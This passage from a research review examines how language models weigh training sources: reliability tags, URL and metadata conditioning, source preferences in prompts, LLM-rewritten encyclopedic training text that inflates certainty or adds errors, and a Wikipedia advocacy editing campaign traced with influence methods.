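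The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. The researchers then asked questions about those aliases:

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in stage 1 | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Answer in stage 1 | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Definition in stage 2 | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Question after stage 2 | Does the model answer as if bgn were Darwin? | Does the model answer as if qwe were Curie? |

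The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently. Each tag appeared with definitions for about 320 people, and the model learned to predict the text of both sets of definitions equally well. Yet it answered more questions correctly about the aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

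Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model did not distinguish between them. It distinguished between them more as the tags became more predictive. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model internalised the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions. If the same thing happens in pretraining, a model would internalise an encyclopedia's occasional errors more strongly because the encyclopedia is usually right.

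In this experiment, "reliable" means only that a source agrees with the other training documents, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a source repeating common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could look reliable.

One result does not fit the idea that the model simply learned to trust the reliable tag. In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. The model was better at giving the name behind an alias for aliases defined with this new tag than for those defined with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one. Possibly, the first stage mostly taught the model to give less weight to the unreliable tag, and this partly carried over to the reliable tag. If so, an unfamiliar website would start with no penalty.

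The effect also depended on details of the training:

- It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. This may be partly because small models don't know enough about the people to connect a definition with the answers.
- It weakened as the batch size (the number of documents the model processes before each adjustment) grew, and it practically disappeared when a batch contained the whole dataset.
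- On questions about names, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

### A possible mechanism

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the way training adjusts a model. For any document, the gradient is a long list of numbers that describes how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Let d be the gradient for a definition and q the gradient for a question about the same alias. If plain gradient descent takes a small step of size η to learn the definition, the loss on the question changes by roughly

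change in question loss ≈ −η (d · q)

The product d · q is large when the two gradients point in the same direction. In that case, learning the definition also improves the answer. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without changing its answers.

In the first stage, aligning the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions would do little harm, while doing the same for unreliable definitions would push the model towards wrong answers. Training may therefore settle on parameters for which only definitions with the reliable tag affect answers much. The researchers checked this before the second stage began and found that gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with gradients for the matching questions.

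The cause of the alignment is less certain. Earlier research found that training in small batches favors parameters for which the gradients of different batches agree, which is consistent with the weaker effect in large batches. But large batches also made the model worse at everything else in the experiment, so the comparison does not establish that this preference causes the alignment.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the tag from the model's internal activity while it answered a question. The probe did no better than chance. The tag therefore seems to matter when the model learns the statement, and may leave no accessible record afterwards. The model probably does not retrieve a fact's source to determine whether to use the fact in an answer.

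Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning a pretrained model on artificial data. A much smaller model, trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers, showed a weak version of the effect, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary language. Web text is far messier than either dataset. A website has no fixed tag, its reliability varies by subject, and few of its claims have a neat set of matching questions elsewhere. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce something like trust in a source, but they don't measure how strongly it does so in a commercial model.

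### Adding a label to each document

Developers usually discard a page's web address before training, so the model can only infer the source from the text unless they add a label that identifies it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how labels affect the number of facts a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with each fact appearing 100 times, and the models stored up to about 1 bit per parameter. They then mixed in biographies of 100 million other people, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. These were too many people for the model to learn much about any of them.

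The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the number of bits stored fell by a factor of up to 20. This is a more extreme case of the competition for room that produces thresholds in data mixtures. A special token at the start of each useful biography made the loss much smaller:

| Times each useful fact appeared | Loss without a label | Loss with a label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
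| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not given |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not given |

Every loss in the table is relative to a model that saw each useful fact 100 times and trained on no low-value text.

Summaries of this result give different numbers. The short conference version, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), says that the label reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold, while its presentation slides describe a tenfold improvement. In a model with 100 million parameters, these figures would correspond to about 100 million bits without the low-value text, 5 million with it, and 50 million with both the low-value text and the label. The tenfold improvement is the increase from 5 million to 50 million bits.

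The model could learn which label marked the useful text without being told, because the facts after that label recurred during training. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the label to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and they suggest that models could identify knowledge-rich domains on their own in the same way.

The comparison is limited because the low-value biographies differed from the useful ones only in how rarely each person appeared. They used the same sentence templates and were neither false nor badly written. When the researchers instead filled seven eighths of the training text with constantly repeated biographies of 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as before. The label therefore identified text that was worth memorising, and a site that kept repeating the same false claims could presumably gain the same advantage.

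Labels may also help less on the real web, where an encyclopedia article and a product listing already look different. The useful and low-value biographies looked the same until the researchers added the label.

### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, using a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to use the label but not to predict it. The last 10% of training uses documents without labels, which prepares the model for ordinary prompts. A model trained with labels to the end averaged only 50.3% on ten tests when tested without them.

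A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo, including the unlabelled final phase, averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. A standard model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and reached 56.7% only after 240 billion tokens, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data. Gao and colleagues also found gains with two other web collections and with models of up to 8 billion parameters, though they had the resources for only one run of each.

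Domain names helped the model by grouping similar documents, rather than through their reputation. When the researchers replaced every domain with a meaningless string, so that all Wikipedia articles shared one code and all pages from another site shared a different one, the average was still 56.7%. Labels that described a document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%.

A model could still learn which group of pages is most useful when the groups are labelled with meaningless codes, as happened with the random tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that the labels help the model organise its training pages without the model learning anything about their quality. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

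Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a narrower benefit. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, putting each page's full web address before 90% of the text and mixing in the other 10% throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, such a model matched a standard model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test prompt included five solved examples. Without examples, the two models' final average scores were almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

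The same study found no gain from labelling pages with a quality score or a broad topic. It also failed to reproduce the benefit of MeCo, but it used different training data and testing software.

A follow-up changed the conclusion about quality scores. In FineWeb-Edu, the rounded scores have only three levels, because the developers had already removed pages that scored below 3. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, gave the score to one decimal place instead, and this sped up training about as much as the web address did. The table gives the average on nine tests, with five solved examples in each prompt:

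| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| The part of the address after the domain | 46.9% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3% |

The domain alone gave about half the benefit of the full address. The rest of an address often summarizes the page, so some of the gain from web addresses comes from information about the content, not the source. Using the address and the detailed quality score together gave no lasting improvement over using just one. The differences are also small, at most one percentage point.

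### Labels as instructions about style

A model trained with source labels also responds to them in a prompt. Gao and colleagues tested their MeCo model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. It answered 54.7% correctly with no label, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with 4chan's address. When the researchers made up an address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, the average score over all ten tests rose by half a point. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing much less toxic.

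The model's parameters, and so whatever facts it has stored, are the same in all these cases. The label changes what kind of page the model continues, and a page on a trivia site is more likely to contain a correct answer than a thread on 4chan. This shows that the model has learned what different sites are like, but not that it absorbed more from the better ones during training.

None of these labelling experiments measured what a model learns when two labelled sources disagree.

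### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

If training text contains a correct and an incorrect answer equally often and gives no hint about the source, the model can rely only on the answers themselves. Krestnikov created this situation by pairing each mathematics problem with one right and one wrong solution.

Measuring a preference here is harder than it looks. A common method compares the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. Suppose errors can take ten forms, all equally likely. A model that simply copies the frequencies in its training data would give the right answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer would win every comparison by ten to one, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead added up all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced:

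share = P(right) / [P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that copies the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50% on this measure. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Comparing the right answer only with the wrong one from the training data would have given 77.6%, which exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer. In the main comparison, smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they gave some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training.

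When all errors of a type followed the same false rule, models preferred the right answer in 43.5% to 48.8% of cases, depending on model size. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which raises the probability a model assigns to them. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model preferred the right one in 49.3% of cases, which is practically no preference.

An earlier version of the study attributed the advantage of right answers to compression. A true rule covers many problems at once, while each random error must be stored separately. By this reasoning, a false rule should lose more often if it takes longer to describe. Krestnikov tested this by making false rules more complicated, and the share of right answers did not rise. The current version withdraws the claim but keeps the word "compression" in its title.

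Predictability explains the results better. In another experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied how the training data picked one. The table gives the share of the right answer for a model of 474 million parameters:

| How the data picked the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the last digits of two numbers in the problem | 49.2% |
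| From the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.4% |

When the model could learn the pattern behind the errors, the right answer lost its advantage. Comparing random picks with picks based on one digit gave the same result in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The right answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer that the pattern selected, and the remaining probability was spread over the other errors, so the 43.4% does not mean that the model had come to prefer the wrong answer. It may just have become less sure of its arithmetic.

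A model can favor the right answer even when the error is consistent. When a simple false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the model with 86 million parameters still favored the right answer, at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

Frequency had a stronger effect than any of these differences. When solutions based on a consistent false rule made up 60% of the data, the model favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When they made up 80% of the data, it favored the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

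Krestnikov also tested real prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. The altered copies replaced names according to a fixed list, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favored the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. These were small models that had seen nothing else about France or Japan. A full-sized model would have seen many other documents that contradict the altered version.

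Learning which sources to trust may not protect a model from an error that many pages repeat. In the experiment with random tags, the unreliable tag stood out because other documents contradicted it. If a group of sites gave the same false account, each would help the model predict the others, and each could look like a useful source.

### Sources named in the prompt

When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds, and often the names of their publishers, are in the prompt while the model writes its answer. If the model prefers one of these sources, it may have learned from many documents that people defer to official figures, or later training may have taught it to do so. The preference doesn't necessarily mean that the model absorbed more from that publisher in training.

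In one version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before the question. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, including for new aliases. But the definition and its tag were in the model's context when it answered, so it did not need to store the definition.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measures such preferences in 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places, products and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a social media user or a named individual. Because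 everything was fictional, the models could not rely on facts or reputations from training.

For each pair, the researchers calculated

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses table A. If naming the sources raises it from 50% to 65%, the preference for A's source is 15 percentage points. They presented every pair in both orders, because models often favor an option for its position.

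All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no available source. The models' combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

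Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set a government table against a social media claim and presented the claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables, attributed to the same user | 30 points |
| Two identical tables, attributed to different users | 34 points |

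Naming a second supporter of the social media claim had little effect, and the models still favored the government's claim. But when the same table was printed twice, every model favored the social media claim, even when both copies came from one user. The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

Telling models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Together with an instruction to consider the sources, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the original preferences, including for kinds of sources not in the fine-tuning data.

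A model's answers about credibility do not always match its choices. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

The tests leave out much of what happens in real use. The models answered without first reasoning through the evidence, and most are well behind current models. Real pages also differ in style and plausibility, while the tables in these tests were deliberately alike. Schuster and colleagues describe which sources the models favor but do not claim that the ranking is right, and a government source is not always the better one.

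The SMeL Test (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), a benchmark that Gustaf Ahdritz and Anat Kleiman introduced in 2025, comes closer to testing judgement by checking whether a model ignores untrustworthy documents in its prompt. None of the models they tested consistently relied on the more trustworthy sources, and larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. This is compatible with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, because their figures are averages over thousands of choices. A model can favour official sources on average and still follow an anonymous page in many individual cases.

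## Encyclopedia-style text written by language models for training

High-scoring web pages are scarce relative to the largest training runs. Su and colleagues estimate that DCLM contains about 1 trillion unique tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. A run of that length on DCLM alone would repeat its pages about 15 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns after about four epochs.

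Encyclopedic text may tolerate even less repetition. In one experiment, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept a source's share of the training run fixed and varied how much of that share was repetition. A 4% share, for example, could come from one pass over a large sample or four passes over a sample a quarter of the size. Two passes over Wikipedia text did little harm, but more than two raised the model's loss sharply. Mathematical text tolerated repetition much better.

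Developers who want more reference-style text than people have written can have a language model produce it. Some have the model rewrite existing pages, and others have it write new textbooks.

### From web pages to articles and textbooks

Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced Wikipedia-style rephrasing in 2024, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They prompted a model to paraphrase web pages "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". A fairly small model can do this because the facts come from the web page. The prompt doesn't mention hedges, dates or sources.

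For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues used this prompt and four others on a much larger scale. The collection holds 6.3 trillion tokens, and a 12-billion-parameter model called Mistral NeMo wrote 1.9 trillion of them:

| Original pages | What the model wrote | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring (403 billion tokens) | Wikipedia-style version | 336 billion |
| High-scoring (451 billion tokens) | Wikipedia-style version | 373 billion |
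| High-scoring | Questions and answers | 500 billion |
| High-scoring | Passage restating the page's knowledge | 304 billion |
| High-scoring | List of key facts | 203 billion |
| High-scoring | Condensed version | 158 billion |

The two Wikipedia-style sets total 709 billion tokens, roughly 190 times as much text as Olmo 3's developers had from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

Rewriting also gives a claim extra weight that the number of epochs does not reflect. A claim on a high-scoring page can appear in the original and all five rewritten versions, so one pass over the collection may include it six times.

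Su and colleagues split each page into segments because the model tended to oversimplify long passages. For Wikipedia-style rewriting, a segment and its instructions had to fit within 512 tokens. A segment from the middle of a long page may therefore reach the model without the author's name, the date or a warning that appeared at the top.

Researchers tested the rewritten text by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Rewriting the low-scoring pages raised the average test score by 1.5 points, although the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. In another comparison, the training data included the high-scoring pages eight times, and replacing four of those copies with rewritten text raised the average by 0.9 points.

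Textbook generation relies more on what the model learned in its own training. For the first phi models, Microsoft researchers trained small models on textbooks and exercises written by a larger one. Cosmopedia, a collection from the company Hugging Face, contains 25 billion tokens that the model Mixtral 8x7B wrote. An error in such a textbook may come from what the model learned and not appear on any web page.

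The French company Pleias chose Wikipedia as its source, had a language model rewrite and expand key articles, and trained small models on the resulting collection, SYNTH. This gives the selected articles far more influence than their length would suggest, although a language model wrote most of the training text.

### Which styles make the best training text?

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared prompts, generator models and source pages under the same conditions. In the standard setup, a 1-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, rewrote FineWeb pages that had an educational score of 4 or 5. The researchers mixed the result with an equal amount of original text from the same high-scoring pages and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens. They then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks:

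| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Original DCLM pages only | 13.77 |
| Rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Original high-scoring FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
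| Rewritten as passages restating the page's knowledge | 11.81 |

Pages rewritten in Wikipedia style did better than the original pages but worse than DCLM's unrewritten pages. Question-and-answer text generally did better than encyclopedic prose. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of that advantage may come from the text's resemblance to the tests. When a different model generated the text, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test of questions about passages, by almost 19 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test.

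Original web text still helped. A model trained only on tutorials scored 12.32, compared with 14.30 for the half-and-half mixture. For mathematical word problems, the two scores were nearly equal, at 15.20 and 15.31. When the researchers varied the rewritten share from 10% to 90%, scores were highest between 60% and 80%. Adding the original pages mainly restored common sense and general language understanding.

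Cosmopedia scored 10.33 and SYNTH scored 10.03. Niklaus and colleagues tested both without original web text, so the low scores do not show how useful either would be in a mixture.

The researchers also rewrote poor pages, with educational scores of 0 or 1:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Poor pages, unrewritten | 8.83 |
| Poor pages rewritten as tutorials, mixed with poor pages | 9.63 |
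| High-scoring pages, unrewritten | 11.82 |
| Poor pages rewritten as tutorials, mixed with high-scoring pages | 12.99 |
| High-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials, mixed with high-scoring pages | 14.30 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that rewriting can turn noisy pages into useful training text. The third and fourth rows support this, but the mixture also covers a wider range of subjects and sites, which may explain part of the gain. A run that mixed high-scoring pages with unrewritten poor ones would show how much of the gain comes from the rewriting. "Useful" here means that the text improves benchmark scores, and a poor page's false claims could still survive in the tutorial.

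Larger generators did not write better training text. With the mathematics prompt, text from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 led to a score of 15.31, and text from the 27-billion-parameter version led to 14.76. Rewriting therefore takes little compute. Niklaus and colleagues made their own collection, FinePhrase, with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote about 33 million tokens per hour on one graphics processor. At that rate, a single processor could in under five days write as much text as Olmo 3's entire Wikipedia and Wikibooks source contains.

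### Paraphrases compared with repetition

Developers also rewrite text because they expect a model to learn a fact better from several wordings than from repeating the same one. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that this is true only under some conditions, and that changing the genre helps more than changing the wording.

One experiment used 36 documents that were too recent for the open model OLMo 2 to have trained on: computer science papers, American legal opinions and medical case reports. OLMo 2's pretraining then continued for 100 steps, each mixing some version of the documents with ordinary web text. One model trained on the originals, and another cycled through the originals and nine paraphrases. Others trained on versions written as a textbook chapter, a blog post, and questions and answers. Every model trained on the same number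 of tokens about the documents.

The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly. In these runs, the researchers kept the settings of OLMo 2's original pretraining, with 1,024 sequences of text in each batch:

| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
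| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and new genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases did no better than repetition here. They did help in small batches, where a model trained repeatedly on one text soon overfits, memorising the wording at the expense of everything else. With 64 sequences per batch, the model's performance on inferences peaked after about 20 exposures to the originals and then fell sharply, but with paraphrases it kept improving until about 40. Large batches contain more unrelated text, which seems to prevent overfitting. Paraphrases also did not help a model with 1 billion parameters.

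Batch size may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether paraphrasing helps models learn facts. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and found that paraphrasing raised recall of invented biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%. Another team used batches of 2,048 and found that paraphrasing made factual learning worse. Pretraining generally uses large batches, so the claim that paraphrasing works better than repetition probably applies less to pretraining than to small-scale training on a few documents.

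The model in the last row of the table trained only on the new genres and never saw the original documents, yet it answered the most questions about them. It was worse than the other trained models at completing sentences taken closely from the originals. A model can therefore learn a document's claims without learning its wording, and a developer who removes the document but keeps the rewritten versions will not remove those claims.

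Lee and colleagues tested facts from papers, court opinions and case reports, all of them worth teaching to the models. The method does not require a statement to be true, so models would presumably also learn a false claim better if it appeared as a textbook chapter, a blog post and an answer to a question.

### What a rewritten sentence loses

Suppose a user called marsh_walker posts this on a local history forum on 14 March 2011: "I think the mill shut around 1962, or so my uncle told me." A model rewrites it in encyclopedic style as "The mill ceased operations in 1962." This invented example loses five things:

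| Lost information | Forum post | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think" | None |
| Approximation | "around 1962" | "in 1962" |
| Speaker | marsh_walker | None |
| Date of the statement | 14 March 2011 | None |
| Source | The speaker's uncle | None |

The rewritten sentence may well be true, but it is phrased as an established fact, and a model trained on it has no way to learn that it rests on one person's memory of a conversation. If models do absorb more from text that resembles a reliable source, the new style could also make the model more likely to treat the claim as true. The experiments on rewriting have not tested this.

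*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) trained small models to rewrite web pages faithfully. One page of job interview questions included an answer to a problem about binary numbers, written as "i THINK" and a line of reasoning. The rewritten page drops those words and presents the reasoning as a plain explanation. DCLM's classifier placed the original page at the 4.8th percentile for quality and the rewritten one at the 97.9th. The answer was correct, but similar edits could also raise the score of a page with a wrong answer.

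Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a statement. They had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. The basic measure is

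distortion = sentences whose certainty changed / all sentences

Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though for scientific findings, two of the five raised and lowered it about equally often. Sentences that originally expressed little certainty were the most affected. Four of the models made 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain.

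Repeated rewriting can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Something similar could happen when a developer takes a web page that one model has already polished and rewrites it for training.

When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of distorted scientific paraphrases fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the instructions removed the bias on average but left many individual sentences wrong.

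These figures depend on a judgement that people also find difficult. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly, although GPT-5.4-mini matched their average view better than a typical rater did. The study also did not use Wikipedia-style prompts, forum posts or the model that wrote Nemotron-CC's text. It shows that paraphrasing often changes how certain a text sounds, but the rate in training data could be higher or lower.

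### Few measurements of factual errors

Su and colleagues did not check whether Nemotron-CC's rewritten text was accurate or faithful to the original pages. They suggested that misinformation introduced by the rewriting might explain why scores fell slightly on some tests, but left the question for later work.

Yu and Xiong rewarded their rewriting model for producing text that a quality rater scored highly and that stayed close to the original in meaning, structure and length. They checked its faithfulness by comparing the key points of 30,000 pages with the rewritten versions, and about 95% of the points survived. Their model left out far fewer points than two earlier methods, including Maini's Wikipedia-style prompt. This check measures agreement with the original page, so a false claim that survives counts as a success.

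The study's examples show how rewriting can introduce errors. One page listed five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, including the number of deaths in each army. A version of the rewriting model trained without the rewards for faithfulness added that the operation began on 19 May 1915, more than three weeks after the Allied landings of 25 April. Even the version trained with those rewards described the deaths as "casualties", which usually includes the wounded, and added a mention of "initial advances".

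Of the six generators that Niklaus and colleagues compared, SmolLM2 had the worst arithmetic. Only 57.3% of the equations it wrote under the mathematics prompt were correct, compared with 78.9% for Qwen 3, a model of the same size. 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits, and when given an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it wrote a problem asking who he was. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text had the highest benchmark scores. They averaged 16.55 across the four new styles, while those trained on Qwen 3's text averaged 14.49. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this difference to variety, since most of Qwen 3's outputs began in the same way.

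Lee and colleagues found something similar when they used eleven generator setups to rewrite their documents. How much a model learned from the rewritten versions had no clear relation to how accurately the generator itself answered questions about the documents.

Few other measurements exist. None of these studies counts how many false claims from ordinary web pages remain after rewriting, how many new ones rewriting adds, or how often a model trained on the rewritten text repeats them.

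### Does filtering first remove the risk?

Rewriting usually starts from text that has already passed a filter, which removes some of the weak claims that rewriting could strengthen. Most of Nemotron-CC's rewritten text comes from high-scoring pages, and even the low-scoring pages had passed rule-based filters that remove much of the spam. High-scoring pages also tend to look authoritative already, so rewriting changes their form less.

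The reply is weakest for pages whose form changes most when they are rewritten. Nemotron-CC includes 336 billion tokens of Wikipedia-style text made from low-scoring pages, almost as much as from high-scoring ones. Su and colleagues chose that style for low-scoring pages because it reduces noise and errors in the writing, but such flaws are also some of the signs that a page is unreliable.

Some developers also filter after rewriting. Yu and Xiong rewrote a general sample of web pages and then kept the versions that DCLM's classifier scored highly. With the Wikipedia-style prompt, 42.5% of the versions that passed came from pages that would have failed in their original form. With Yu and Xiong's own rewriting model, the share was 63.5%. Polishing by a model can itself raise a text's score.

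Adding the Wikipedia-style text did not reliably improve test scores. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, adding it to high-scoring original pages lowered the average score from 35.4 to 34.0, while adding text from Yu and Xiong's model raised the average to 36.7.

Even when developers filter pages before a language model rewrites them, the usual classifiers do not check facts, so the model can restate a false claim from a high-scoring page in several ways.

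## Encyclopedias edited or generated with an agenda

Developers specifically choose Wikipedia as training data, so the weight they give it also applies to whatever its volunteers have added. Some volunteers edit to promote a company or a cause. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied one such campaign and concluded that it already influences leading language models. A company can also publish a rival encyclopedia, as Elon Musk's xAI did with Grokipedia.

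Text written to advance an agenda can still be true. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, the group in the study, add sourced facts about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. They had made 125 edits to 115 articles, and Brazilek and colleagues report that the edits follow Wikipedia's rules. The researchers disclose that they work with animal-welfare organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

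### Matching edits to questions

The study's first test used TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed to find the training documents that most influence a model's prediction. It measures how closely a document's gradient (how training on it would adjust the model) matches a question's:

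1. Calculate the gradient for a document and the gradient for a question.
2. Adjust both so that a few very large numbers, or features common to all the questions, don't dominate.
3. Compress both and scale them to length 1, giving D for the document and Q for the question.
4. Calculate the score, D · Q.

The closer the score is to 1, the more similar the two adjustments would be.

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search 160 billion tokens of pretraining text. The highest-scoring passages often did not state the fact, and many only mentioned common names or similar kinds of facts. Keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding those that changed the model's prediction.

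Brazilek and colleagues ran a far smaller search. They took 36 animal-welfare sections from the campaign's articles and paired each with another section of the same article, such as a company's history. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they scored the 72 sections against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. The table gives the campaign's share of the highest-scoring sections, which would be 50% by chance:

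| Sections | Welfare questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The model evidently connects the sections with their subject. But the test does not show that the edits changed Llama, because TrackStar can score text that a model has never trained on. And almost any text about animal welfare should match a welfare question better than a list of store locations does.

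### Estimating the effect of removing an edit

The second method, MAGIC, estimates how one particular model would have turned out without a given document. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive to do for every document. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead give each document a weight w, where 1 means that training includes it and 0 means that training leaves it out. They then work backwards through every training step to calculate g, the rate at which the loss on a question changes as w changes. The estimate is

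loss without the document ≈ loss with the document − g

If the loss on a question is 2.000 and g is −0.003, removing the document should raise the loss to about 2.003, so the document had helped a little.

The method keeps everything else fixed, including the order of the documents. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. However, MAGIC works only if small changes in the weights smoothly affect training, which is not true of many standard training recipes. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise reports that whether the estimates are valid depends on the recipe.

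Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 five times on 118 sections from the campaign and 118 random passages from WikiText, a collection of highly rated Wikipedia articles, changing the order of the documents each time. On welfare questions, the ten most influential documents all came from the campaign in all five runs. On the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from it.

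A random ranking would put ten campaign sections at the top less than once in a thousand tries, so luck does not explain the result. But the comparison was easy because most random Wikipedia passages have nothing to do with farm animals. The researchers deliberately chose unrelated passages to keep the two groups distinct. Welfare text from outside the campaign might have ranked just as high, and they suggest testing this.

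Finally, they trained one model on the campaign's sections and another on the random passages, and measured perplexity on both sets of text:

| Model | Campaign sections | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on campaign sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

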